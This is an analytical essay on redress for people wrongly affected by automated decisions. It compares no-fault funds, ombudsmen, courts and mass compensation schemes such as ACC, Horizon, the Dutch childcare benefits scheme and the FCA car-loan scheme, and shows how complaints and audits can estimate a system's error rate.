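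ACC accepts more than two million claims a year, according to its *Statement of Intent 2026 2030*. It takes an average of 0.88 days to decide whether it covers a simple claim and 49.1 days for a complicated one (*Third Quarterly Performance Report*, 2026). Complicated claims include injuries from medical treatment, which require working out whether the treatment or the illness caused the harm. Claimants don't have to prove blame for either kind of claim, so the difference in time comes mostly from how hard it is to establish what happened.

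ACC spent NZ$8.1 billion on treatment, rehabilitation and compensation in a year, up NZ$4.9 billion from a decade earlier, and has a plan to avoid a NZ$26 billion deficit (RNZ (2026)). Much of the growth comes from people staying on the scheme longer. About 9% of those receiving weekly compensation are still receiving it a year after their injury, up from around 5% a decade ago, according to Insurance Business' *ACC's rehabilitation gains mask a growing levy risk*. Even when a scheme quickly decides whether to pay someone, it still has to decide how long the payments should last.

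### Proposals for AI funds

People harmed by AI seldom receive any money. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), which classified the responses to recorded AI incidents, found compensation in 65 of them, or about 6%. Even in those cases, the people harmed usually had little say in whether they were compensated or how much they received.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) made one of the early proposals for a fund. It starts from the legal principle that people are generally liable only for harm they could have foreseen. Some AI systems fail in ways their makers could not have anticipated. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow, and it learned to recognise the snow. If a failure was unforeseeable, a court might find nobody liable, or it might stretch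 the law to help the victim. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think the law could take decades to settle, leaving victims and developers uncertain.

One proposal is to create "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the funds that repay savers when a bank fails. Each industry would have its own scheme, run by its existing regulator. AI companies would have to contribute, because a voluntary scheme would mostly attract the least reliable ones. They would pay in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. A claimant would explain why she deserved compensation and would lose her right to sue only if she accepted the award.

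The schemes would also cover cases in which a lawsuit would be too expensive or complicated, as it would be for most small losses from automated decisions. But Erdélyi and Erdélyi also report a widespread view that guarantee schemes should ideally cover only substantial losses, which might leave someone who lost €400 with nothing. They do not recommend where to set the threshold.

The claims process comes from a narrower proposal by the legal scholar Tracy Pearl for a fund for victims of self-driving car crashes. Buyers and sellers of the cars would finance the fund through a tax, and participating manufacturers would have to share data and help improve designs. Pearl's fund would pay in full, but only for injuries and deaths.

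More recent work treats funds and insurance together. *Acting with AI* (2026), on liability for AI agents, suggests that insurers could use logs of an agent's interactions to set premiums, charging less for systems with good safeguards and more for those allowed to drift from their instructions. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists fair and effective compensation among the neglected questions in research on AI harm. To provide such compensation, a fund would first have to define what counts as harm.

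### What would a fund pay for after a refused loan?

Erdélyi and Erdélyi start with a bank whose lending software unexpectedly discriminates, and ask whether the bank can sue the supplier. But a woman refused a loan because of somebody else's debt needs a fund that lets her claim for her own loss.

A no-fault fund cannot define the covered harm as being refused, because correct refusals also hurt people. An applicant who would not have repaid a car loan also goes without a car, and may need the money more than someone who was wrongly refused. If software refuses 300,000 people, 20,000 of them wrongly, and a fund pays each of the 300,000 €400 (invented figures), the fund spends €120 million, of which €8 million reaches people who were wronged.

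To avoid this, the fund would have to decide which refusals were wrong, and that is already the hard part of an internal appeal or an ombudsman's investigation. Removing the need to prove carelessness does little to help the woman, because her main problem is showing that the lender's decision was mistaken.

Physical injury suits a fund much better. A broken wrist is a harm whatever caused it, and a doctor can confirm it with an X-ray without judging anybody's conduct. The cause can still be hard to establish, as it has been in the vaccine programme.

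New Zealand's scheme avoids disputed judgements even in medicine. Under the Accident Compensation Act 2001, a treatment's failure to work is not in itself an injury. The Act also excludes injuries that result solely from a "resource allocation decision", such as a hospital's choice of which patients to operate on first. A lender's decision about who gets a loan is rather similar.

A credit fund could avoid some of these problems by adapting the injury table to cover events that are easy to verify. One entry might be "a debt belonging to another person was on the applicant's file on the day of the refusal". The credit agency's correction of the file would prove the claim. The fund would then presume that the error caused the refusal and pay a fixed €400, perhaps within days.

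A fund using such a table would pay some of the wrong people. An applicant with a false debt on her file would get €400 even if the lender would have refused her anyway, while an applicant with accurate data would get nothing, even if a badly built model had given far too much weight to his postcode. These errors seem acceptable for mistaken identity, duplicated records and system failures, where the payments are small and the facts are clear, but the table offers nothing to people who object to how the model weighs accurate facts. And since a fund pays only money, the woman would still have to ask the lender to reconsider the loan.

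### Would companies become careless?

The usual objection to no-fault funds is that they weaken the incentive to prevent harm. A company that pays the same levy whatever it does saves nothing by making fewer mistakes. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge this problem in existing accident schemes. A fund can respond by investigating how each injury happened or by letting insurers recover money from whoever caused it, but both bring back the legal inquiry that makes courts slow.

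Their answer is to charge riskier companies more. Suppose two lenders each handle 100,000 applications, and one wrongly refuses 500 people while the other wrongly refuses 2,000. If every wronged applicant claims €400, the fund pays out €1 million. With a flat levy, each lender pays €500,000. If the levy is proportional to wrongful refusals, they pay €200,000 and €800,000, and the less accurate lender could save €600,000 by becoming as accurate as its competitor.

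However, a lender's claims record also depends on how many of the people it wronged apply to the fund. Suppose the careful lender explains its refusals clearly and half of the people it wronged apply, while the careless one sends vague letters and only a tenth do. The careful lender then has 250 claims and owes €100,000, while the careless one has 200 and owes €80,000. The careless lender pays a smaller levy because it explained its refusals poorly.

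People generally notice when they are injured at work, so ACC can adjust larger employers' levies to their claims records. They are less likely to notice a wrong automated decision, so a regulator would do better to check a random sample of each lender's refusals and base the levy on the errors it found. *Acting with AI* would base premiums on safeguards. That doesn't depend on complaints either, but a company might install safeguards that look good to an insurer and achieve little.

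The American vaccine tax does not depend on a manufacturer's safety record, so the incentive to make safe vaccines must come mainly from regulators and the remaining threat of lawsuits. An AI fund with a flat levy would need similarly strong supervision, which few industries that use automated decisions have.

### The Post Office Horizon schemes

Governments have also set up compensation schemes after computer systems contributed to large-scale harm. These schemes follow an official admission that the state, or a company it owns, did wrong, so they are not pure no-fault funds. As with no-fault funds, governments must choose between paying everyone a fixed sum and assessing each person's loss.

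Horizon, the accounting software in Britain's post offices, showed shortfalls that did not exist. The state-owned Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran the branches cover these shortfalls with their own money. Hundreds were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting. People made these decisions, but they trusted the software's figures over the subpostmasters' word. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and in 2019 the High Court ruled that the system was faulty.

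By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1.67 billion, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) gives the legal cost of running each scheme as a share of the redress it has paid.

| Scheme | Claims received | Settled | Paid | Legal cost of running it |
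|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme, for people who were neither convicted nor part of the lawsuit | 14,609 | 12,260 | £1,026m | 9% |
| Appeals from the Shortfall Scheme | 120 | 26 | £17m | 28% |
| Group Litigation Order scheme, for people who sued and had no conviction | 486 | 457 | £235m | 5% |
| Overturned Convictions, for people cleared by the courts; closed in June 2025 | 111 | 71 | £68m | 26% |
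| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme, mostly for people cleared by Parliament | 535 | 505 | £319m | 1% |

(The Convictions Redress Scheme took over the 40 unsettled cases from Overturned Convictions, so the two rows overlap.)

The legal costs of running the schemes come to £126 million, about 8% of redress. The government and the Post Office have also paid £56.5 million for claimants' lawyers and experts. These sums exclude other running costs, such as officials' wages, so the full administrative cost is higher.

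The Shortfall Scheme opened in May 2020 for six months, because the Post Office expected only a few hundred claims. It stopped taking new ones in January 2026, and 1,326 claims were still awaiting an offer at the end of July. The Group Litigation Order scheme is due to end on 31 December 2026, more than seven years after the court ruling.

The Post Office also ran the Overturned Convictions scheme until that scheme closed, so it was deciding what to pay people it had prosecuted. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) that groups representing claimants have criticised several government schemes for this lack of independence. The public inquiry into Horizon recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people harmed by the state. The business department saw advantages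 in the idea but doubted the body could be ready in time to take over the existing schemes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters, and often ordered them to repay tens of thousands of euros. A computer model selected some of the parents for checks by scoring their applications for risk, and it counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Harsh rules and suspicious officials then caused much of the harm. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

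A few weeks earlier, ministers had promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. More than 69,000 people applied. Each application received a quick first check, then a full assessment of whether the parent was owed more. By October 2024, more than 50,000 applicants had completed the full assessment or declined it (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2024). Officials finished the rest by the end of 2025, five years after the promise, according to a ministerial letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

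Wronged parents had received €40,400 on average after the full assessment, only about €10,400 more than the €30,000 minimum. Most of the money could therefore be paid without the full assessment. The assessment was still useful, because some parents were owed far more than the average and it caught mistakes in the first check. If half of the applicants were wronged parents, payments at that average would total about €1.4 billion, before any compensation for further losses.

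Parents who lost a house or a business because of the repayment demands can claim for those losses separately, but that part of the scheme is unfinished. They have been able to choose between a foundation that works from the parent's own account of what happened and a committee that assesses actual losses. The foundation's route has paid an average of €72,937, and the committee's about €26,000. When members of parliament asked how this could be fair, the government replied that the two routes attract different parents and use different methods. Those differences may explain much of the gap, but a parent cannot easily tell whether she chose the right route for her losses.

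The government has tried to shorten the wait with an online portal, settlement agreements and a system for sorting objections (Ministerie van Financiën, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). It aims to finish at the end of 2027, seven years after it promised the €30,000 (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

### Fixed sums or individual assessment

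Claimants who accept a fixed sum do not have to prove how much they lost. In the Group Litigation Order scheme, subpostmasters could take £75,000 or ask for a full assessment. The National Audit Office found that once the department had a complete claim, it took an average of 24 working days to pay a fixed sum and 147 to pay a fully assessed claim.

Claims took 224 working days from registration to final payment for a fixed sum and 521 for a full assessment. Completing the claim took up most of that time, about 200 days for a fixed sum and 374 for a full assessment. Fixed sums therefore saved more time on gathering evidence, such as old accounts and medical reports, than on assessing it. People with simple claims were probably more likely to choose the fixed sum, so part of the difference would have existed anyway.

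Fixed sums may also have lowered legal costs. The Overturned Convictions scheme began with individual negotiations and added a fixed offer of £600,000 in 2023. Its legal costs were about £159,000 for each of its 111 claimants. The Convictions Redress Scheme offered £600,000 from the start and has spent about £3,200 per claim on legal costs. Both schemes compensate people for wrongful convictions, but the older one first had to work out how much compensation to pay for them.

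More people claim when they know what they will get. New claims to the Shortfall Scheme rose after it introduced fixed sums. Britain's scheme for the Windrush generation compensates long-settled immigrants whom the Home Office wrongly required to prove their status. Monthly claims fell from around 200 to fewer than 50 in its first year. The Home Office concluded that people distrusted it and thought the likely awards too small to be worth the effort. Claims rose substantially only after it announced higher payments.

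A fixed sum is quick to pay, but it is too high or too low for almost everyone. A subpostmaster who had to make good a £2,000 shortfall gets £75,000, and so does one who lost £70,000. The business department accepts that it will pay some people too much or too little, because claimants get their money sooner. In the Group Litigation Order scheme, 158 people took the fixed sum, while the others have received roughly £670,000 each on average. The fixed sum would have been grossly unfair to them if they could not have chosen a full assessment.

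The choice still leaves some unfairness, because the people who most need the money quickly are the most likely to settle for less than they lost. For example, a subpostmaster who expects £90,000 from a full assessment would, on the average figures, wait about 14 months longer for the extra £15,000. If she is old or in debt, she may take the £75,000 instead. Most of the British schemes now offer interim payments, which help claimants pay urgent bills while the assessment continues.

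Introducing a fixed sum late is also unfair to people who have already settled. Some subpostmasters had accepted much smaller offers from the Shortfall Scheme before £75,000 became available to everyone with an eligible claim. The scheme has since had to pay about £120 million to top up earlier settlements.

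## One batch of wrongful decisions taken through each route

Suppose an online marketplace's software confuses sellers with banned users who have similar names, and closes 20,000 accounts by mistake. Each seller loses €400 in sales. They all notice, because they can no longer log in, and 5% of them, or 1,000 people, seek redress. (The number of errors and the take-up rate come from the opening example, and the loss is also invented.)

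To compare the routes, we take the same 1,000 people through each one separately and assume that every route is open to them. Real sellers would have less choice, because financial ombudsmen don't generally cover marketplaces and a no-fault fund for automated decisions is still a proposal.

### The five routes side by side

An asterisk marks an assumption. The other figures come from internal appeals under the DSA, the dispute bodies Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights, the British financial ombudsman, British Columbia's online tribunal and New Zealand's accident scheme. The staff cost comes from a survey of car-loan lenders in the FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme*. The median answers were 52.5 minutes to process a complaint and £22 an hour for the employee, which works out to about £19 a case.

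| Route | Time to outcome | Cost per case, and who bears it | Proof required | Binding? | Remedy | People helped, of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | 2 weeks* | £19* in staff time; the company | Whatever the appeal form accepts | The company carries out its own decision* | Account reopened | 300* |
| Dispute settlement body | 65 days on average | €100*; the company | A short form; the company supplies the file | No | Account reopened, if the company agrees | 35 to 350* |
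| Ombudsman | Up to 8 weeks with the company, then under 3 months in half of cases | £1,175; companies, through fees and a levy | Little, because staff gather the evidence | Yes, if the complainant accepts | Payment, correction or both | 300* |
| Small-claims court | Median of 198 days; about 2 years if contested | C$2,109; mostly taxpayers, plus C$125 in fees that the loser generally pays | Breach, causation and loss | Yes | Usually money | 500* |
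| No-fault fund | 1 day for a simple claim, 49 for a complicated one | £19* in staff time; companies, through a levy* | That a listed event happened | Yes* | €400*, but the account stays closed | 800* |

The last column multiplies the 1,000 claimants by the share who succeed. Users win 30% of internal appeals under the DSA, and the British ombudsman also finds for the consumer in 30% of cases. At User Rights, about half of cases pass the first check, and the share of those complainants who then get what they want ranges from under 7% for Meta to 69% for TikTok. The 80% for the fund is the American vaccine programme's rate for 2025, and the 50% for the court is a guess.

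These success rates come from mixtures of right and wrong decisions, but every closure in this batch is wrong. An internal reviewer who recognised 90% of wrong closures would reopen 900 accounts, not 300. The order of the routes in the last column is therefore much less reliable than the differences in time, cost and legal force. The table also overstates the court's results, since few people would sue over €400. If 1% of the sellers sued, the court would help 100 sellers.

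Even the fund reaches only 4% of the sellers.

### Ten times as many complaints

If half of the sellers sought redress, every number in the last column would rise tenfold and the ranking would stay the same, provided each route could handle 10,000 cases at its usual speed. Some could, since the British ombudsman closes that many in a little over two weeks and Appeals Centre Europe now receives that many in about three months. At its recent pace, the Canadian tribunal would need 18 months for 10,000 more claims, on top of its backlog. The court would drop from second place to last for anyone who needed an answer soon.

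The fund's ranking would depend on how it decided claims. New Zealand's accident scheme could easily handle 10,000 simple claims, but the American vaccine programme would need years to decide them.

Cost matters more at this volume. The ombudsman would spend £11.75 million on 10,000 people who had lost €4 million between them, while internal appeals would cost about £190,000. The marketplace could spend even less by investigating one complaint properly and reopening the other 19,999 accounts.

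### A large and lasting loss

Suppose each seller earns her living through the account and loses €50 for every day it stays closed. She would lose €700 during a two-week internal appeal, €3,250 during 65 days at a dispute body, about €7,350 during five months with an ombudsman, and €36,500 during two years in court.

The fund falls from first place to last because €400 covers only eight days of the loss. The internal appeal is the best way to stop the loss, but it doesn't normally compensate for the weeks already lost. The ombudsman can award the whole amount, which is over the small-claims court's C$5,000 limit, though an ordinary court with a lawyer is now worth considering. A seller in this position would do best to use the fastest route to get the account back and an ombudsman or court to recover the money.

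### Reopening the account during the review

An interim measure could prevent most of this loss by reopening the account until someone has decided the complaint. The difficulty is that the marketplace doesn't know which closures were wrong. Let q be the chance that a closure was wrong, u the daily cost to the seller of staying closed, and h the daily harm to other people if the marketplace reopens an account that it was right to close. Reopening does more good than harm if

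qu > (1 − q)h

Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine. With q at 35% and u at €50, reopening is worthwhile if h is below about €27 a day. That might be true of a seller accused of misleading product descriptions, but not of one accused of stealing card details.

A marketplace can often reduce h while keeping most of the benefit. It could let the seller take orders but hold her earnings until the review ends, so that a fraudster would have little to gain. It would also need to review these cases quickly, or people would appeal just to keep trading.

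### Deadlines and urgent cases

A rule that the complainant wins if the company misses a deadline protects people from stalling, but it achieves little if the company can ignore the result, as the default decisions against Meta showed. If the result is binding, people who weren't wronged can also win by default. Suppose 10,000 wronged sellers and 10,000 real fraudsters all appeal, and the marketplace can review 5,000 cases before the deadline. If it reviews them in random order, the other 15,000 people win automatically, and about 7,500 of them are fraudsters.

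The British system for financial complaints is milder. A lender that misses its eight-week deadline risks having to pay the ombudsman's case fee, which gives it a reason to respond on time, but someone still reviews the case before the customer can win.

Triage, or taking urgent cases first, makes better use of the same staff. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers can close 100 cases a week and have 1,000 waiting. In 100 of them the seller loses €350 a week, and in the others €10. If reviewers take the cases in random order, the sellers lose €242,000 in total before they get a decision. If they take the urgent ones first, the total falls to €89,000, and the other sellers wait only half a week longer on average.

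Everyone has a reason to call their case urgent, so the marketplace should judge urgency from its sales records instead of a tick box. Complicated cases may also need a separate queue. The British car-loan scheme leaves out the largest 0.5% of loans for this reason, and those borrowers can still complain individually.

### Paying people who never complained

That scheme is the most ambitious current attempt to compensate everyone affected by a shared fault. It concerns loan commission, not automated decisions, but a company correcting 20,000 account closures would face many of the same choices.

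British car dealers arranged loans for their customers and received commission from the lenders. Many of these deals allowed the dealer to earn more by raising the customer's interest rate, often without telling her. On 30 March 2026 the FCA (2026) confirmed a compensation scheme for loans taken out between April 2007 and November 2024.

Each lender searches its records for loans on which nobody told the customer about one of three things: commission linked to the interest rate, unusually high commission, or a contractual tie between lender and dealer. It first tells people who have already complained what it owes them. It then writes to other customers it may owe money, and they have six months to join. Customers don't have to discover or prove the problem, but they still have to answer a letter.

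Most payments follow a formula, a compromise between a fixed sum and an individual assessment. For newer loans, the lender estimates the customer's loss by assuming a fair interest rate would have been 17% lower, for example 8.3% instead of 10%. It then pays the average of that loss and the commission, plus interest. If the estimated loss is £500 and the commission was £900, the customer gets £700 plus interest. Caps reduce about one in three of these payments.

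The regulator expects 75% take-up on 12.1 million eligible agreements, with an average payment of £829. Lenders would pay £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion to run the scheme, or about £180 in running costs for each agreement paid.

The original proposal assumed 85% take-up and put the total bill at £11 billion. The law firm CMS points out in *FCA Motor Finance Redress Scheme* that the lower take-up assumption accounts for much of the apparent saving. At 75% take-up, the original plan would have paid out £7.3 billion, slightly less than the final one.

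Evidence for the new figure comes partly from older schemes. British banks mis-sold payment protection insurance alongside loans, and surveys suggest that about 69% of eligible customers complained. The FCA attributes 3.9 percentage points of that to letters from firms and 7.5 to a publicity campaign. Another scheme automatically included members of the British Steel pension fund unless they opted out, but still reached only 74.4%.

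The marketplace could do better than any of these, because it can reopen all 20,000 accounts without waiting for the sellers to reply. It might need a reply before paying the €400. If 75% of the sellers replied, 15,000 would get the money, compared with 800 from the fund.

### How much the scheme saves

The regulator estimates that, excluding compensation, handling car-loan complaints one by one would cost lenders almost £8 billion, which is £6.3 billion more than the scheme. Customers would spend 33 million hours on their claims instead of 10 million.

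The FCA CBA Panel, which reviews the regulator's cost-benefit analyses, called this comparison unrealistic in *CBA Panel advice* (2026). The ombudsman and the courts probably couldn't handle so many cases, and lenders might set up a joint process. The estimate includes £7 billion in ombudsman fees, at £680 a case plus a further £476 for some or all cases. That implies at least six million cases, or 27 years' work at the ombudsman's current pace. The scheme is very likely cheaper than individual complaints, but £6.3 billion is not a forecast of what lenders would save.

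### Four legal challenges

Lenders do not yet have to pay anyone under the scheme. The car-finance companies of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole challenged it in court, as did the consumer organisation Consumer Voice. On 2 July 2026 the Upper Tribunal suspended the rules on calculating and paying compensation, on terms that the regulator and the challengers had agreed. This is also an interim measure, but it protects the companies, which keep the money while the case runs.

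The tribunal chose the later of two possible hearing dates to allow expert evidence and make the regulator disclose more about its calculations (Law360, *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*). The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, payments should begin in 2027. If the tribunal rejects it, the regulator could consult on a new scheme, which might delay compensation until 2028 or later, or it could tell lenders to resolve complaints individually (FCA, *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*).

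Both sides object to the formula. Consumer Voice's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* puts the underpayment at £4.6 billion or more compared with a version of the scheme that pays 8% interest, and argues that the regulator had no adequate evidence for its flat percentages. Mercedes-Benz Financial Services argues that the same percentages would overcompensate customers of lenders owned by car manufacturers, and that the regulator put too much emphasis on "speed and operational simplicity".

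The carmaker's lender also objects to how the scheme treats old claims. A court would expect the customer to prove that someone had deliberately concealed the commission, but the scheme presumes concealment unless the lender disproves it. The regulator defends this presumption by arguing that customers could rarely get the evidence. The court in Bayreuth reasoned similarly when it presumed that banks rely on credit scores.

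Consumer Voice accuses the regulator's chief executive of using a call to threaten it with adverse consequences if it sued, according to International Adviser's *FCA boss accused of threatening consumer group over £9.1bn car loan scheme*. The regulator rejects that description of the call and accuses Consumer Voice of hiding its ties to a law firm that profits from claims.

On 26 November the regulator admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when calculating the 17% figure. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) reports an average effect of less than £10 per agreement. That amount is trivial for one borrower, but the error could delay the case because two of the challengers were about to submit expert evidence.

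### Speed against accuracy

Under the original timetable, people who had already complained about newer loans would have received their money by November 2026, according to the FCA's *Transcript of a conference call led by Nikhil Rathi* (2026). The challengers based much of their case on the shortcuts that made this speed possible.

Some customers would accept a rougher answer to get their money sooner. Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final* that 89% of 590 people surveyed, who had complained or were considering it, wanted the option of an immediate offer. Of those, 61% would accept an offer in line with the scheme. Barclays began making such offers, but anyone who accepts one cannot ask for more if the courts later raise the payments. After finding its error, the regulator asked Barclays to pause.

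For account closures, a quick decision doesn't have to be final. Suppose a quick review takes one week and recognises 60% of wrong closures, while a careful review takes ten weeks and recognises 90%. If a seller loses her last review, her account stays closed for a year in total. (All of these figures are assumptions.)

| Process | Average time a wrongly closed account stays closed |
|---|---|
| Quick review only | 21.4 weeks |
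| Careful review only | 14.2 weeks |
| Quick review, then careful review of every rejected complaint | 6.6 weeks |
| Quick review, then careful review if the seller asks and 11.5% do | 19.7 weeks |

The 11.5% is the share of refusals that Medicare Advantage patients appealed. Combining the two reviews works far better than either alone, but most of the benefit disappears if sellers have to ask for the second one. This favours automatic referral, which Medicare Advantage plans must use. Automatic referral also costs more, because the careful reviewer has to look at rejected fraudsters too.

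In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) supports a second look for a different reason. Abiri argues that people are more likely to accept a system's authority if they can challenge its decisions before an impartial reviewer. Abiri also wants published timelines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. The argument is theoretical, but the marketplace would need both corrections, because the software may close a reopened account again if the faulty name match remains.

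### Mass and machine-written claims

Making claims easier also attracts companies that file them in bulk. According to the FCA, about 90% of the car-loan commission cases that reached the British ombudsman in the first quarter of 2024/25 came through professional representatives. These companies can charge over 30% of the compensation, or about £250 of an average payment, for a claim that the customer could make for free. Some customers have signed up with several companies, and lenders then have to sort out the overlap. But the companies' advertising probably also brings in many wronged people who would otherwise never have complained.

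Many bulk claims are probably weak, though not necessarily fraudulent, judging by how sharply complaints about irresponsible lending fell once the ombudsman began charging representatives. The charge doesn't apply to consumers who complain directly, so it wouldn't stop an individual who uses a chatbot to write a complaint.

The figures on representatives show who submitted a complaint, not whether software wrote it, so they can't show how common machine-written claims are. But if a claim costs €0.10 to produce and a fund pays €400, filing is profitable whenever the chance of success is above 0.025%. If someone filed 200,000 false claims and the fund mistakenly accepted 2% of them, it would pay 4,000 false claims, five times as many as the 800 honest ones in the table.

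Rejecting complaints because they look machine-written would be a mistake, since honest sellers may also use software to explain what happened. It is safer to check facts the marketplace already holds, such as whether the account existed and which rule closed it, and to pay once per account. A scheme that starts from the company's records, as the car-loan scheme does, makes it hard to claim for invented customers.

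Fraudsters can still pose as the company and send fake compensation offers. The regulator plans to publish a list of the lenders making early offers, so customers can check whether a letter is genuine.

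## Estimating a system's faults from complaints

The marketplace's 20,000 mistaken closures were an assumption. In practice, nobody knows at first how many of a system's decisions are wrong, and complaints are often the only evidence available to people outside the organisation. Complaints can't establish an error rate on their own, because people choose whether to complain. But they can rule out some error rates, and they can reveal a problem before anyone knows its size.

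### What 600 successful appeals reveal

Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 applications. Applicants appeal 1,000 of the refusals, and reviewers overturn 600, an overturn rate of 60%. If the reviewers are always right, 600 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 400 were correct, but we can't tell from the appeals how many of the other 99,000 were wrong.

Lowest possible error rate: 600 ÷ 100,000 = 0.6%

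Highest possible error rate: (600 + 99,000) ÷ 100,000 = 99.6%

The upper figure is implausibly high, but lowering it requires an assumption about who appeals. People with proof of a mistake are probably more likely to appeal, so unappealed refusals may be correct more often than appealed ones. But other people don't appeal because they never learn that software made the decision, or because they give up on the form. Pi and colleagues list restricting people's ability to contest a decision as a tactic organisations use, so a low number of complaints may only mean that complaining is hard.

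With a random audit, the lender can measure the error rate among the 99,000 unappealed refusals instead of assuming it. The lender selects 400 of them at random, and reviewers examine these as thoroughly as they would an appeal. They find that 20 were wrong.

- Error rate among unappealed refusals: 20 ÷ 400 = 5%
- Wrong refusals that nobody appealed: 5% × 99,000 = 4,950
- All wrong refusals: 4,950 + 600 = 5,550
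- Error rate: 5,550 ÷ 100,000 = 5.55%
- Share of wronged applicants who appealed: 600 ÷ 5,550 = about 11%

A different sample of 400 files would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error of the 5% is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or 1.09 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% range of 2.86% to 7.14%, or 2,836 to 7,064 of the unappealed refusals. Adding the 600 errors found among the appeals gives an overall error rate of 3.4% to 7.7%. Those 600 add no sampling error, because the reviewers looked at every appeal.

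Auditing 400 files narrows the range from 99 percentage points to about four. This formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If the audit had found no errors, a common approximation (three divided by the sample size) would put the upper limit on the error rate among unappealed refusals at 0.75%.

The auditors must also contact the applicants, because a false debt looks genuine in the lender's own file.

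### If the reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers recognise a share s of wrong refusals and mistakenly overturn a share f of correct ones. If w is the true share of wrong refusals, the share they overturn is o = sw + f(1 − w), which rearranges to

w = (o − f) ÷ (s − f)

If s is 90% and f is 2%, the true error rate is 3.4% among unappealed refusals and 66% among appealed ones. The overall rate falls from 5.55% to about 4.0%, and the share of wronged applicants who appealed rises to 16%.

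Reviewers distort the estimate most when they mistakenly overturn correct refusals, because nearly all the audited refusals are correct. If they overturned 5% of correct refusals (f = 5%), their mistakes could account for all 20 errors the audit found. The lender can check this by giving some of the files to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer.

### Testing a company's own target

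People outside the company usually can't run an audit because they don't have the files. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper by three Meta employees, sets out what can be proved from appeals without an audit. It starts from the point that unrepresentative appeals make an estimate of the error rate unreliable but still give a lower limit on the number of errors. Whoever chose to appeal, there were at least as many wrong decisions as appeals that rightly succeeded.

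In their example, a platform removes one million posts and has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It then reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. That is 4.7%, so it has missed its target. Some reversals may have been goodwill gestures or mistakes, but they would have to make up more than 36.2% of the total to rescue the target, since

1 − 30,000 ÷ 47,000 = 36.2%

The platform has missed its target once genuine reversals pass 30,000. This happens after about 64% of them have arrived, so nobody has to wait for the last appeal to know the target was missed.

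In the lender's case, the 600 reversals would disprove a claim that at most 0.5% of refusals are wrong. They could not disprove a claim that at most 2% are wrong, but the audit does.

The reviewers must have judged the original decision on the evidence available when it was made. By this standard, Instagram did not err if it received the potter's business registration only on appeal. Her case still counts as wrong for the purposes of redress, because she needed her account back and a fully informed reviewer would have reversed the suspension. An organisation has to record whether it reversed a decision because of an error or because of new evidence, or nobody can tell afterwards.

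Passing the check proves little, because a company can keep reversals down by granting fewer appeals. If it lets people appeal only 2% of its decisions, reversals can never reach 3% of all decisions. Agarwal and colleagues propose that companies report such a result as "uninformative".

They also warn against checking whether reversals exceed the top of an audit's range, a comparison many analysts would find natural. If moderation gets worse, a sound audit finds more errors and the top of its range rises too, so reversals almost never exceed it. When they do, the most likely explanation is that the reversal and audit records cover different decisions.

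The DSA makes platforms publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but it doesn't define accuracy or require a target to be set in advance. A platform could therefore define accuracy as the share of decisions that were not overturned on appeal. Rejecting more appeals would then improve its published figure.

Complaints about inaction can also be used to calculate an upper limit on the share of violations a platform catches. If a platform removed a million posts, all of them rightly, and later confirmed 140,000 reports of violations it had left up, it caught at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 88%, of the violating posts. The calculation works only if the million includes everything the platform removed, by whatever process.

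### Finding a fault without measuring it

To decide where to investigate, a regulator needs only a sign that one group, product or version of the software is doing unusually badly, not an error rate. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), clinicians' feedback on software that writes up medical appointments pointed to transcription errors, especially about medication and treatment. The feedback could not show how large the risk was, but a hospital could use it to decide what to check first.

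The simplest method is to compare a group's share of complaints with its share of decisions. If applicants over 60 receive 10% of a lender's decisions and make 25% of the complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

Drug regulators often receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took the drug, so they compare the reports with one another. The same comparison works for complaints about software. As an example with invented figures, suppose a lender has just introduced a new version of its scoring model.

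| | "That debt isn't mine" | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Older versions | 90 | 1,410 | 1,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of mistaken-debt complaints in the two rows:

(60 ÷ 200) ÷ (90 ÷ 1,500) = 30% ÷ 6% = 5

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds instead:

(60 ÷ 140) ÷ (90 ÷ 1,410) = 6.7

A common rule of thumb in drug safety is that a proportional ratio of at least 2 is a signal if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% range here is about 3.7 to 6.7, so the lender should look at how the new version matches debts to people.

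These ratios can hide a real increase in errors or show one that didn't happen. If the new version made ten times as many errors of every kind, all its complaints would rise together and the ratio would be 1. If the lender fixed some other fault and the 140 other complaints fell to 60, the proportional ratio would rise to 8.3 even with no increase in mistaken debts.

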